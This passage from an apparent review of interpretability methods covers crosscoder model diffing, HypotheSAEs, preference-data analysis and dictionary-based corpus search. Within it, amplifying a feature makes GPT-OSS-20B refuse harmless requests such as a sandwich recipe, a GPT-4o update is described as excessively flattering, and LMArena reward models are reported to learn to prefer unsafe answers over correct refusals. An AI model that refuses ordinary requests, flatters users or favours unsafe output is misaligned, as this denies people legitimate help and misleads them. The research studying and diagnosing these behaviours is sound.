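
A feature found in Llama corresponds to American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Strengthening this feature turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority. At high strengths, Llama described the United States even when asked to describe Italy or India.

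For these two features, they repeated the test on 30 prompts and had Claude rate the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The lack of effect in the other model could also be due to a badly translated direction, a weakness this test shares with the exclusivity score.

The evidence is better for the CCP feature than for the American one. Weakening the CCP feature changed Qwen's normal behavior, so the feature seems to contribute to its refusals. Weakening the American feature had no notable effect, and Llama's answers were already balanced. The experiment shows that Llama can be pushed towards American exceptionalism along this direction, but not that it normally leans that way.

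The comparison between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B also produced a CCP feature, this time in the DeepSeek model. The paper presents this as a replication in a separate model. But the DeepSeek model is built on a Qwen model, as its name suggests, so the two results aren't fully independent.

### What was expected and what wasn't

Jiralerspong and Bricken say they had hypothesised the political features. They compared Qwen with Llama because Rager and colleagues had found that a DeepSeek model refused to answer questions on topics sensitive to the CCP. They nevertheless call the CCP feature an "unknown unknown" in their Anthropic blog post, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026). But it was a known concept, since they could have thought to ask both models about Tiananmen Square.

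The copyright feature is the better example of discovery because the researchers didn't know beforehand that GPT-OSS-20B often refuses requests for song lyrics or passages from novels, while the DeepSeek model tries to provide them. When they strengthened the feature, GPT-OSS-20B refused harmless requests on copyright grounds, including one for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe. Weakening it reduced the refusals, but the model mostly invented text instead of reproducing the original, and its answers became much less coherent. The feature therefore affects refusal but not the model's memory of the work.

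The other finding in GPT-OSS-20B is a feature for the model's identity as ChatGPT. The feature's automatic description refers only to OpenAI as a research organisation, but strengthening the feature made the model call itself ChatGPT. This evidence is weaker because the model did so reliably only once its answers had started to become incoherent.

The researchers hadn't known about the copyright difference, but anyone who asked both models for the same song lyrics would have seen it. A simple baseline in which a language model compares the models' answers might also have found it, if the prompts included such a request. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report trying this baseline, so their study shows that a crosscoder can reveal an unexpected difference, but not that one was needed to find it. The method was also expensive because describing and scoring the features took about 500,000 queries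 to Claude for each comparison.

### Repeated runs

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs and one ordinary crosscoder on Llama and Qwen. Three of the DFCs reserved 5% of their features for each model and differed only in their random seed. The other two reserved 1% and 3%.

| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
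| American exceptionalism | Missed | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese loans | Missed | Missed | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | Missed | Missed | Missed | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | Missed | Missed | Missed | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | Missed | Missed | Missed | 1 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Missed | Missed | Missed | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea | Missed | Missed | Missed | 1 of 3 |

The paper gives two figures for American exceptionalism, 2 of 3 runs in its results and 4 of 5 in its discussion of limitations. Both are correct, because the second figure also counts the runs with 1% and 3% reserved. Anthropic gives only the second figure. The first is more relevant to someone who plans to train one DFC with 5% reserved, though three runs are too few for a reliable estimate.

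The counts also depend on how similar two features must be to be treated as the same. The 3% run is counted as finding American exceptionalism, but its feature's description is about political rhetoric and "strong claims about American politics, achievements, or defensive statements". In one of the 5% runs, the feature that was counted as CCP alignment is about authoritarian governments in general, with a focus on communist ones. So even five out of five doesn't mean that the same narrow feature appeared in every run.

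The ordinary crosscoder also found a broad version of the CCP feature, but it ranked 1,898th by relative norm. That is outside the top 1,310, the number of features the smallest DFC reserves for each model, but within the number the 5% DFC reserves. The DFC's clearer advantage is that it also found American exceptionalism and the narrower features about China, though the ordinary crosscoder had only one run.

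### Causes and model updates

The comparison doesn't show whether a feature found in only one model results from architecture, because Llama and Qwen also differ in their training data and their developers' choices. To isolate architecture, researchers have to train both models themselves. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models on the same kinds of text. One was an ordinary dense model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Their crosscoder had designated shared features, as in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version, and explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. The mixture of experts had significantly fewer features of its own than the dense model did.

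Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest using the DFC to check model updates. Their example is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering; comparing it with the previous version might have revealed the problem before release. They haven't tested this, and their method may be poorly suited to such comparisons. In preliminary experiments comparing base models with fine-tuned versions, they encountered "mirror features", a problem known from earlier crosscoders. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in a base model and its fine-tuned version, with similar features on both sides.

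## Finding which concepts in a text predict an outcome

A dictionary can also help explain data unrelated to how a language model works. A publisher may want to know what makes people click on a headline, or a political scientist may want to know how the speeches of two parties differ. Each has a collection of texts, with an outcome for every text, and wants a list of concepts that predict the outcome. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which Peng and colleagues cite as a success, introduces a method for this called HypotheSAEs.

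### From headlines to a tested hypothesis

One of their datasets comes from Upworthy, a website known for attention-grabbing articles. The site tested several headlines for the same article by showing each visitor one of them at random and recording the clicks. Movva and colleagues took 14,128 of these tests and kept the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates in each. The outcome to predict is which of the two won. They used about 8,800 pairs to find concepts and 1,000 to choose settings, and held back 4,400 for the final test. The procedure has five steps:

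1. **Embed the texts.** A model from OpenAI turns each headline into an embedding, a single list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. **Train a small dictionary.** A TopK autoencoder learns to rebuild the embeddings from a few features. It needs only about a thousand features, because it has to cover headlines and not all of language.
3. **Select features.** For each pair, the researchers subtract the feature strengths of one headline from those of the other. They then use Lasso, a form of regression that keeps few predictors, to find the features that best predict the winner.
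4. **Describe them.** GPT-4o reads ten headlines on which a feature is strong and ten on which it is weak but still active, and proposes a concept that separates them. It makes three proposals. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, marks 200 headlines for each, and the researchers keep the proposal whose marks best match the feature.
5. **Test the descriptions.** GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out headlines contain each concept, and a regression shows which concepts help predict the winner when the others are taken into account.

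For a numerical outcome, Lasso chooses a coefficient for every feature by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ contains the outcomes, $Z$ contains the feature strengths, and $\beta$ contains the coefficients. When the outcome is a choice between two headlines, a loss suited to yes-or-no outcomes replaces the squared error. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust $\lambda$ until 20 features remain.

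One of the 20 features activated strongly on a headline that ended "What They Found Was A Big Surprise" and weakly on one about cable packages. GPT-4o described the feature as a reference to being surprised, shocked or unprepared. In the held-out data, headlines with this concept won 16 percentage points more often than headlines without it. The difference was significant at a threshold of 0.0025, which was stricter than the usual 0.05 because there were 20 hypotheses.

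Fourteen other concepts also passed. References to photographs or images were associated with more clicks, while questions to the reader and stories about helping a community were associated with fewer. Together, the 20 concepts predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, so most of what decides a winner is still unexplained.

Both headlines in a pair belong to the same article, so the result can't come from surprising articles being more popular. But Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than surprise alone. Headlines that mention surprise may also be vaguer or more emotional, and either could explain the clicks.

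### From a feature to its description

Lasso selects features, but the researcher's hypothesis is a sentence, which may not predict the outcome as well as the feature does. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much can go wrong. Let $Z$ now be 1 when a feature fires on a text and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text contains the described concept. The separation score $S$ is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the feature or concept:

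$$S(\hat{Z}) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat{Z}=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \hat{Z}=0]\,\big|$$

If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision}, \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

Here precision is the share of texts containing the concept that make the feature fire, and recall is the share of texts making the feature fire that contain the concept. If both are 0.9, and the feature and the concept each occur in 10% of texts, the right-hand side is $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$. If the feature's separation score is 0.30, the description's score must then be at least 0.19.

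The limit is too loose to guarantee much in practice. The descriptions had an average F1 of 0.84 across three datasets. F1, which combines precision and recall, is never lower than the smaller of the two, so at that level the right-hand side of the inequality is at least 0.16. This is as large as the whole effect of surprise on clicks. The inequality explains why accurate descriptions help, but only the held-out test shows whether a particular description predicts the outcome.

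### Against topic models and prompting

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods that produce hypotheses in plain language. BERTopic groups texts with similar embeddings into topics, which a language model names. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome through a narrow layer and has a language model describe each unit in that layer. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to produce hypotheses, then prompts it again with examples that those hypotheses predicted incorrectly.

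The first tests had known answers. In one, the researchers gave a Wikipedia article a positive outcome if it belonged to any of five categories, such as Atlantic cyclones or episodes of *The Simpsons*, and each method had to recover those categories. The other tests used the headlines, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches from the 2005–07 US Congress labeled by the speaker's party. Every method produced 20 hypotheses for each of these three datasets.

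| Measure | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of 5 Wikipedia categories (F1) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Recovery of 15 Wikipedia categories (F1) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Recovery of 5 topics of bills (F1) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Significant hypotheses, headlines | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Significant hypotheses, reviews | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
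| Significant hypotheses, speeches | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Cost for speeches | $1.29 | $0.19 | $69.92 | $11.02 |
| Minutes for speeches | 18 | 3 | 905 | 575 |

The headlines give the fairest comparison, because every method could use all the training pairs. HypotheSAEs trained on 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews, while NLParam and HypoGeniC had at most 20,000 of each. Those two methods need a language model to mark every training text, which would have cost over $500 for the full set of reviews. HypoGeniC also used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o.

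The counts of significant hypotheses make the results look more varied than they are. Six of the 15 significant hypotheses about restaurants concern poor service or badly behaved staff. With 10,000 held-out reviews, a regression can detect a small difference even between hypotheses that mean nearly the same thing. HypoGeniC predicted the ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did, but partly because some of its hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience, just restate a low rating.

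Three researchers also rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches. By majority vote, 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs were both helpful and interpretable. BERTopic came second, with seven of 11. Those shares are 77% and 64%, so HypotheSAEs' lead comes mostly from having more significant hypotheses rather than better ones.

### How much the dictionary contributes

HypotheSAEs differs from its rivals in several ways, so Movva and colleagues also tested versions that replaced only the dictionary. They tried selecting numbers directly from the embeddings, compressing the embeddings first with principal component analysis (PCA), and training a narrow layer to predict the outcome.

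| Source of the features | Significant hypotheses | Average predictive score | Average F1 of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 45 of 60 | 0.717 | 0.836 |
| Embeddings directly | 30 of 60 | 0.706 | 0.545 |
| PCA | 23 of 60 | 0.697 | 0.547 |
| Narrow supervised layer | 27 of 60 | 0.699 | 0.640 |

Even without a dictionary, the HypotheSAEs procedure produced 30 significant hypotheses, compared with 24 from NLParam, which produced the most of the three competing methods. Some of HypotheSAEs' lead therefore comes from how it selects and describes features. Adding the dictionary raised the number from 30 to 45 but hardly changed the predictive score. The dictionary's main benefit is that a short sentence can describe its features accurately.

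The researchers then checked whether the hypotheses added anything to earlier work on the same data. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy had found 300 phrases of two or three words that mark Republican or Democratic speakers. Counts of these phrases predicted the party with an AUC of 0.61, which rose to 0.74 when the researchers added 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs. Twenty-eight of the 33 hypotheses remained significant alongside the phrases. The earlier list includes "oil companies" as a sign of a Democrat, but the phrase doesn't show whether the speaker is for or against the companies. The corresponding hypothesis is that the speaker criticises them.

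For the headlines, an earlier study had found that negative words attract clicks. HypotheSAEs narrowed this down to embarrassing situations and responses to offensive behaviour. In both cases, the discovery is mostly a more specific version of what researchers already knew.

### Labels for the outcome but not for the concepts

HypotheSAEs needs labels for the outcome, since Lasso uses the click counts, but not for the concepts. A supervised model can learn from the same clicks and may predict the winner better, but it outputs a prediction for each pair of headlines, not a list of reasons. Supervised methods therefore fail at this task only in the sense that an ordinary predictor doesn't name concepts. NLParam, which is also supervised, does produce a list, though a weaker one.

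Researchers can also combine a dictionary with a trained classifier. SAEfarer, a visualisation tool from *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), shows how dictionary features relate to a classifier's predictions and errors. It therefore explains the classifier, whereas HypotheSAEs explains the data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* instead tests many concepts from a dictionary trained on outside text.

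Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much performance is lost by using named concepts to predict whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B as a detector and compared it with simple classifiers that use dictionary features of the original Gemma. Some of these classifiers used only features whose descriptions predicted the features' activity well. The table gives AUC in percent, first on texts like those in training and then on three sets of less familiar texts.

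| Classifier | Familiar texts | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 99.8 | 92.5 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Published dictionary, all features | 97.1 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Published dictionary, well-described features | 95.2 | 93.8 | 88.2 | 93.0 |
| Dictionary adapted to the texts, well-described features | 96.9 | 96.8 | 95.3 | 94.5 |

The fine-tuned model beat the dictionary-based classifier on familiar texts but usually lost to it on unfamiliar ones. The dictionary may not be the reason, since AUC on the COLING test set fell to 83.1% when Dugan and colleagues took features from the fine-tuned detector instead of the original Gemma. An ordinary probe on the original model's activations might have generalised just as well, but their baselines don't include one. Still, the result shows that a classifier built on described concepts can match or beat a black-box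 one when the texts change.

### What people reward in a chatbot's answers

Developers train chatbots on preference data, in which people compare two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The developers often don't know what these choices reward. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adapted HypotheSAEs to find out and applied it to seven preference datasets.

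They trained a separate dictionary for each dataset on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses. Each has only 32 features, of which about four are active on a pair. After a language model had described the features, the researchers estimated how each one affects the choice:

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta)$$

Here $y = 1$ means the person chose the first response, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The last term, $\ell_\Delta$, is the difference in length, which is included so that a feature doesn't look important just because it is more common in longer responses.

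Even before anyone looks at the choices, the dictionaries show which preferences a dataset could reveal. If both responses to every prompt are equally formal, the choices can't show whether people like formality. In PRISM, one of the seven datasets, the responses differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with a contentious topic. In Community Alignment, where people had the same instructions, the responses differ more in content, because the answers came from one model and were deliberately varied.

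Across the datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model (a language model fine-tuned to predict those choices). The dictionary captures about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but its features have names. The researchers checked the features against 5,000 explanations that people had written for their choices. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

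Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred in Reddit data but less likely to be preferred in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Developers often mix datasets that conflict like this, so a model may get contradictory training.

### Unsafe preferences in LMArena

On LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots, the feature with the largest effect was refusal, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that one chatbot had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had often produced unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

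The researchers reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the edited data. It scored 46.2% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, while the original model scored 8.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Scores on the rest of the test didn't change significantly.

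The same correction changes LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gains 112 rating points and overtakes Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 chatbots move by at least 50 points.

The problem could also be found without a dictionary. Earlier researchers had noticed that training on LMArena data makes models less safe. Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to explain the choices, missed the unsafe preferences and found fewer significant preferences overall. But Movva and colleagues cite another prompting method, by Zeng and colleagues, that did find that many LMArena choices conflict with safety. The dictionary's practical advantage was that it also scored every pair, so the researchers knew which choices to reverse.

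### Concepts that stand in for something else

In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen. The examples suggest that people were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, since most of the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, because 75% of the people choosing describe themselves as politically centre or left.

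Irrelevance is a confounder here because it is associated with both the concept and the outcome, which can make the concept look responsible for the outcome. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn such a link whether or not it is causal. The model might then penalise sustainability even in answers to questions where it is relevant. The correlation is therefore useful to a developer who wants to predict what a model will learn, but misleading to someone who wants to know what people value.

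The speeches have a similar problem. The strongest sign of a Republican in the HypotheSAEs results is the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", followed by references to committee hearings and scheduling votes. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in those years, and the majority party does much of the scheduling, so the phrase probably reflects which party ran the chamber rather than what Republicans believed. A held-out test can't reveal this, because the pattern is just as strong in other speeches from the same Congress.

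*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of national parks. Parks aren't a partisan issue, but mentions of them help predict a speaker's party because some states have far more public land than others.

### Comparing like with like

Their remedy changes only the selection step of HypotheSAEs. The researcher names a covariate, another property of the texts that might distort the comparison, and then looks for differences among texts that have the same value for it. For speeches, the covariate could be whether a speech is about policy or procedure.

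Suppose Republicans gave 80 of 100 procedural speeches and 40 of 100 policy speeches. A feature for unanimous consent fires on half of each party's procedural speeches and on no policy speeches. Republicans gave 80% of the 50 speeches with the feature and 53% of the other 150. The separation score is 0.27, which looks like a clear party difference, but the difference disappears among procedural speeches alone, where the Republican share is 80% with or without the feature.

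Xu and colleagues make this comparison for all features at once by subtracting the group averages:

$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i - \bar{z}^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \bar{y}^{(g_i)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the group that text $i$ belongs to. They run Lasso on the adjusted values and give texts from small groups more weight, so large groups don't dominate the selection.

The adjustment fails when a difference changes direction between groups. For example, if a topic is associated with one party before 2011 and the other party afterwards, the two effects can cancel. In such cases, adding a column for each feature multiplied by the covariate lets Lasso select a feature that matters in only one period.

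They tested both versions on artificial comparisons between two sets of bills, scoring each generated hypothesis 1 if it matched a true difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. When the relevant topics were rare, the version that subtracted averages and reweighted scored 0.73, compared with 0.39 for ordinary Lasso. A control that described 20 arbitrarily divided texts scored 0.35, so ordinary Lasso did little better than chance. However, ordinary Lasso wasn't given the list of topics that counted, as the new method was, and may have found real differences in other topics. A language model given the same information in its prompt scored 0.06.

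When the differences changed direction, the version with extra columns scored 0.60 and ordinary Lasso scored 0.48. That version did no better than ordinary Lasso in the first test, and subtracting averages didn't help in the second, so a researcher has to judge which situation is more likely.

There is little evidence from real data. Xu and colleagues had two specialists per dataset rate hypotheses about the speeches and a set of mathematics lesson transcripts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Hypotheses that only the new method found averaged 3.10, compared with 2.50 for those that only ordinary Lasso found, but each average covers just five hypotheses. In the speeches, procedural talk was still prominent in both lists.

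The method also can't correct for a confounder that nobody has named, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that the remaining differences are causal. The descriptions can help a researcher notice a confounder, much as the judge in SHIFT noticed gender among a classifier's features, but some are easy to miss. Anyone who knows Congress will recognize "I ask unanimous consent" as procedural, but a hypothesis about national parks looks like a finding about policy unless the reader thinks about where the parks are.

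## Finding unexpected patterns in a collection of text

HypotheSAEs needs an outcome, such as clicks, to decide which features matter. Often a researcher has a large collection of documents but no outcome. For example, a developer might want to know how a new model's answers differ from competing models' answers, or whether the training data contain a quirk that a model could copy. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary to turn each document into a list of concepts, then searched the lists for unusual patterns.

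### From a document to a list of concepts

They run each document through a language model, which they call the reader, and record which dictionary features fire. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text, so the same reader and dictionary work on text written by any model or by people. Their reader is Llama 3.3 70B, with a published dictionary of 65,536 features that Goodfire trained on chatbot conversations.

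To get one number per feature for each document, Jiang and colleagues take the maximum over its tokens:

$$v_i = \max_t a_{i,t}$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the strength of feature $i$ on token $t$. Comparisons between collections and searches for correlations use only whether $v_i$ is above zero, so a document that apologises once counts the same as one that apologises in every line.

Taking the maximum preserves brief events that an average would dilute, but it also makes features more likely to appear in long documents. Suppose a feature fires by chance on one token in 1,000. It will appear in about 10% of 100-token documents and 39% of 500-token documents. If one model writes longer answers than another, many features will look typical of it for that reason alone.

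### Comparing two or more collections

To compare collections, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of documents in which each feature fires. They then subtract the highest share among the other collections from the share in the target collection:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\mathrm{target}} - \max_k f_i^{(k)}$$

For example, if a feature fires in 60% of the target model's answers, 40% of one rival's and 15% of the other's, its difference is 20 percentage points (60 minus 40).

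They take up to 200 features with the largest differences and write new descriptions for them, using examples from the collections. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, merges these descriptions into at most ten hypotheses. It then judges whether each answer has the property described in each hypothesis. A hypothesis counts as valid if the share of answers judged to have the property is over one percentage point higher in the target collection.

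The best-known result is that Grok-4, a model from xAI, clarified ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. Jiang and colleagues found this by comparing the models' answers to 1,000 user prompts. One prompt was a garbled riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking how many eggs had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle hadn't mentioned a basket and went through several possible meanings. According to the judge, Grok-4 asked for more context 46 points more often than GPT-5, the next highest model. The difference for offering further help was also 46 points.

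A language model could have found this without the dictionary. Jiang and colleagues tested two baselines in which Gemini lists the differences between the models' answers to each prompt, then either summarises the lists or groups similar differences. The grouping baseline also found that Grok-4 tends to end with an invitation to continue, again with a difference of 46 points. Both baselines detected Grok-4's attention to ambiguity, though with smaller differences of about 18 points.

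The dictionary did better on LLaVA-Next, a text-and-image model whose language component is a fine-tuned Vicuna-7B. LLaVA-Next sometimes added stray words such as "nobody" to its answers. For instance, it refused a request for sexual role-play and then added "nobody likes a dirty talker". Neither baseline's list of valid hypotheses mentions these stray words.

The dictionary's hypotheses described larger differences on average across all the comparisons. They were also more likely to pass the judge's check when several models were involved, but pass rates were similar with only two collections. This helps explain why Kempf and colleagues, who compared only pairs of models, found no clear advantage for an adapted version of this method.

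Results were mixed on collections with known differences. Jiang and colleagues scored each method on Xu and colleagues' scale of 0 to 1. For descriptions of films in different genres, the dictionary averaged 0.75 and GPT-5 averaged 0.90. For chatbot answers in different tones, the dictionary scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored 0.78.

The dictionary's clearest advantage is cost. The table shows how many million tokens each method processed to produce its hypotheses.

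| Comparison | Dictionary | Language model, summarising | Language model, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several leading models | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini with and without an added instruction | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

Jiang and colleagues report that the method uses two to eight times fewer tokens. The saving is largest when many models are compared, because the reader processes each answer only once and researchers can reuse the result in every comparison. These figures don't measure the difference in price, and they exclude the tokens the judge uses.

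### Concepts that occur together

A pattern can also lie within one collection, as when all the French examples in a training set happen to contain emojis. To find such patterns, Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of features that occur in the same documents more often than chance would predict. They measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

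Here $p(i)$ is the share of documents with feature $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both $i$ and $j$. The score is 1 if the two features always occur together, 0 if they overlap as often as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less.

Suppose two features each occur in 12 of 1,000 documents, and 10 documents contain both. Chance alone would predict an overlap of $1000 \times 0.012 \times 0.012 = 0.144$ documents. The score is

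$$\frac{\ln(0.01/0.000144)}{-\ln 0.01} = \frac{4.24}{4.61} \approx 0.92$$

Now suppose that two features each occur in 500 documents and overlap in 300. The overlap is much bigger, but chance would already predict 250, so the score is only

$$\frac{\ln(0.3/0.25)}{-\ln 0.3} = \frac{0.18}{1.20} \approx 0.15$$

The measure is therefore good at finding rare patterns, but it can also give high scores to coincidences. Two features that each occur only once, in the same document, score a perfect 1, so a search has to exclude features that occur in very few documents.

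The dictionary has descriptions for 61,521 features, which makes about 1.9 billion pairs, and many of the high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only high-scoring pairs whose descriptions differ in meaning. They also remove features for grammar and formatting. In real data, they can remove pairs whose features fire mostly on the same or neighbouring tokens, since the two features may describe the same thing.

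### Ten planted texts among 990

The search was tested on 990 ordinary documents from the Pile and ten added texts with a planted pattern. The planted texts were in Croatian with many emojis, discussed the rules of baseball in slang, or gave conservative opinions about economics in an academic tone. The dictionary recovered these patterns. The baseline, a language model that read all 1,000 documents and listed up to ten correlations, found them in some runs but not others, depending on the order of the documents.

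A larger test used 10,000 documents. The language model couldn't read them all at once, so it received ten batches of 1,000. The table shows the number of batches in which the model found each pattern, for different shares of planted texts. The last two rows cover the same texts, which link economics to both a tone and a political view.

| Planted pattern | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
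|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The dictionary again recovered the patterns, but its test was easier. The language model had to include a pattern among ten guesses, whereas the dictionary succeeded if a relevant pair appeared anywhere among its candidates. Jiang and colleagues identified relevant pairs with keywords chosen for the patterns they had planted. The keywords were loose enough to count a feature for Russian as Croatian, or one for "valley girl" speech as slang. The test shows that the dictionary's candidates included the patterns, but not that someone who didn't know about them would have noticed them.

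On real data, the search found that offensive language in internet comments tended to occur with mentions of race, gender and religion. In the Pile, it linked software to a question-and-answer format, and biographies to lists of categories. The first pair comes from the Stack Exchange forums and the second from Wikipedia, two of the Pile's main sources. Jiang and colleagues say that a language model failed to find similar pairs, but the hypotheses they list from that model include the link between software and the question-and-answer format.

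### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues made their most convincing discovery in the training data of Tulu-3, an open chat model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B on a published set of prompts and answers. They searched 10,000 of these examples for features of the prompts that correlated with features of the answers. Mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for writing formulas) in the prompt correlated with "hope" in the answer.

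This made no obvious sense, so they read the examples on which both features fired. Many answers to mathematics problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". They then compared parts of the dataset to find which prompts had such answers, and listed five properties of prompts that might trigger the phrase. Two of these were having several numbered parts and including a character, as word problems do.

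To find out whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit, the researchers wrote new prompts with different combinations of these properties. Tulu-3 used the phrase when a problem had several parts and a character, even in some programming problems, and used it less often when a problem had one part and no character. Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B never used it.

According to their paper, the Tulu-3 developers used another model to write the training answers, and the phrase came from that model's formatting instructions. It isn't clear whether they meant Tulu-3 to learn it.

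Nobody had a reason to look for a link between numbered lists and hope, so this is an unknown concept in the sense used here. The language model baseline missed it. Many of the baseline's hypotheses in a published sample of 20 are trivial, such as that requests for an English translation receive one. Jiang and colleagues don't report trying a simple count of repeated phrases, which would probably have found "I hope it is correct" in the answers. But a count wouldn't have shown which prompts trigger the phrase, and the programming problems show why that matters.

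### Clustering and retrieval

Jiang and colleagues also used the lists of concepts to cluster similar documents. Clustering with ordinary embeddings tends to group documents by topic. Because each feature has a description, a researcher can instead keep only the features related to a chosen aspect of the text and group the documents by those.

The researchers tried this on 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping the 500 features whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning". One group of solutions used words like "first" and "then", another connected its steps with "so" and "since", and a third went straight through the calculations. Ordinary embeddings grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or time, and so did embeddings that accept instructions, even when instructed to group by reasoning style.

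In retrieval, the researcher describes a property and the system ranks documents by how well they fit. When the query described a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the dictionary features returned one that repeated itself ("de la peur et de la peur et"). Across six collections, the dictionary features generally matched or beat the other retrieval methods, and combining them with the strongest of those methods worked better than using either alone.

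Comparing collections and looking for correlations are discovery tasks, while retrieval starts from a known concept. Clustering can be either. In the mathematics example, the researchers chose to examine reasoning style but didn't specify the three styles in advance.

### What the reader can't find

As with SHIFT, the search can't find a concept that is missing from the dictionary. Jiang and colleagues repeated the planted test with dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model. One with about 16,000 features recovered none of the patterns, probably because it often lacked the relevant features; for example, none of its descriptions contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". A dictionary with 65,000 features for the same model recovered some of the patterns but also returned many more irrelevant pairs.

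Even the main dictionary has about 4,000 features with no description, possibly because Goodfire removed many features for harmful content. Such a removal would be a serious problem for someone checking training data for that content. When Jiang and colleagues searched the Pile for sexually explicit text, the dictionary scored 0.06 and a method based on ordinary embeddings scored 0.44, where 1 means all the relevant texts come first. The missing features may partly explain the dictionary's low score, although it still had at least one feature for erotic stories.

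The software that ran the reader was also limited to 2,048 tokens, so the analysis covered only shorter texts. A long report or court judgment would have to be split, which could hide a pattern that links its beginning to its end.

People still have to decide which results are interesting, and their choice can affect which finding they report. In a study of five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Jiang and colleagues looked for links between prompts and answers that had become stronger with each model. They found about 70 pairs of features and chose one "largely out of interest". It linked role-play to poetic descriptions of nature. From this they guessed that newer models, when playing a character, more often describe objects as if they were alive. They tested this with 185 role-play prompts. Such descriptions did become more common over the generations, and GPT-5 produced them almost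 every time.

### Where one model predicts text better than another

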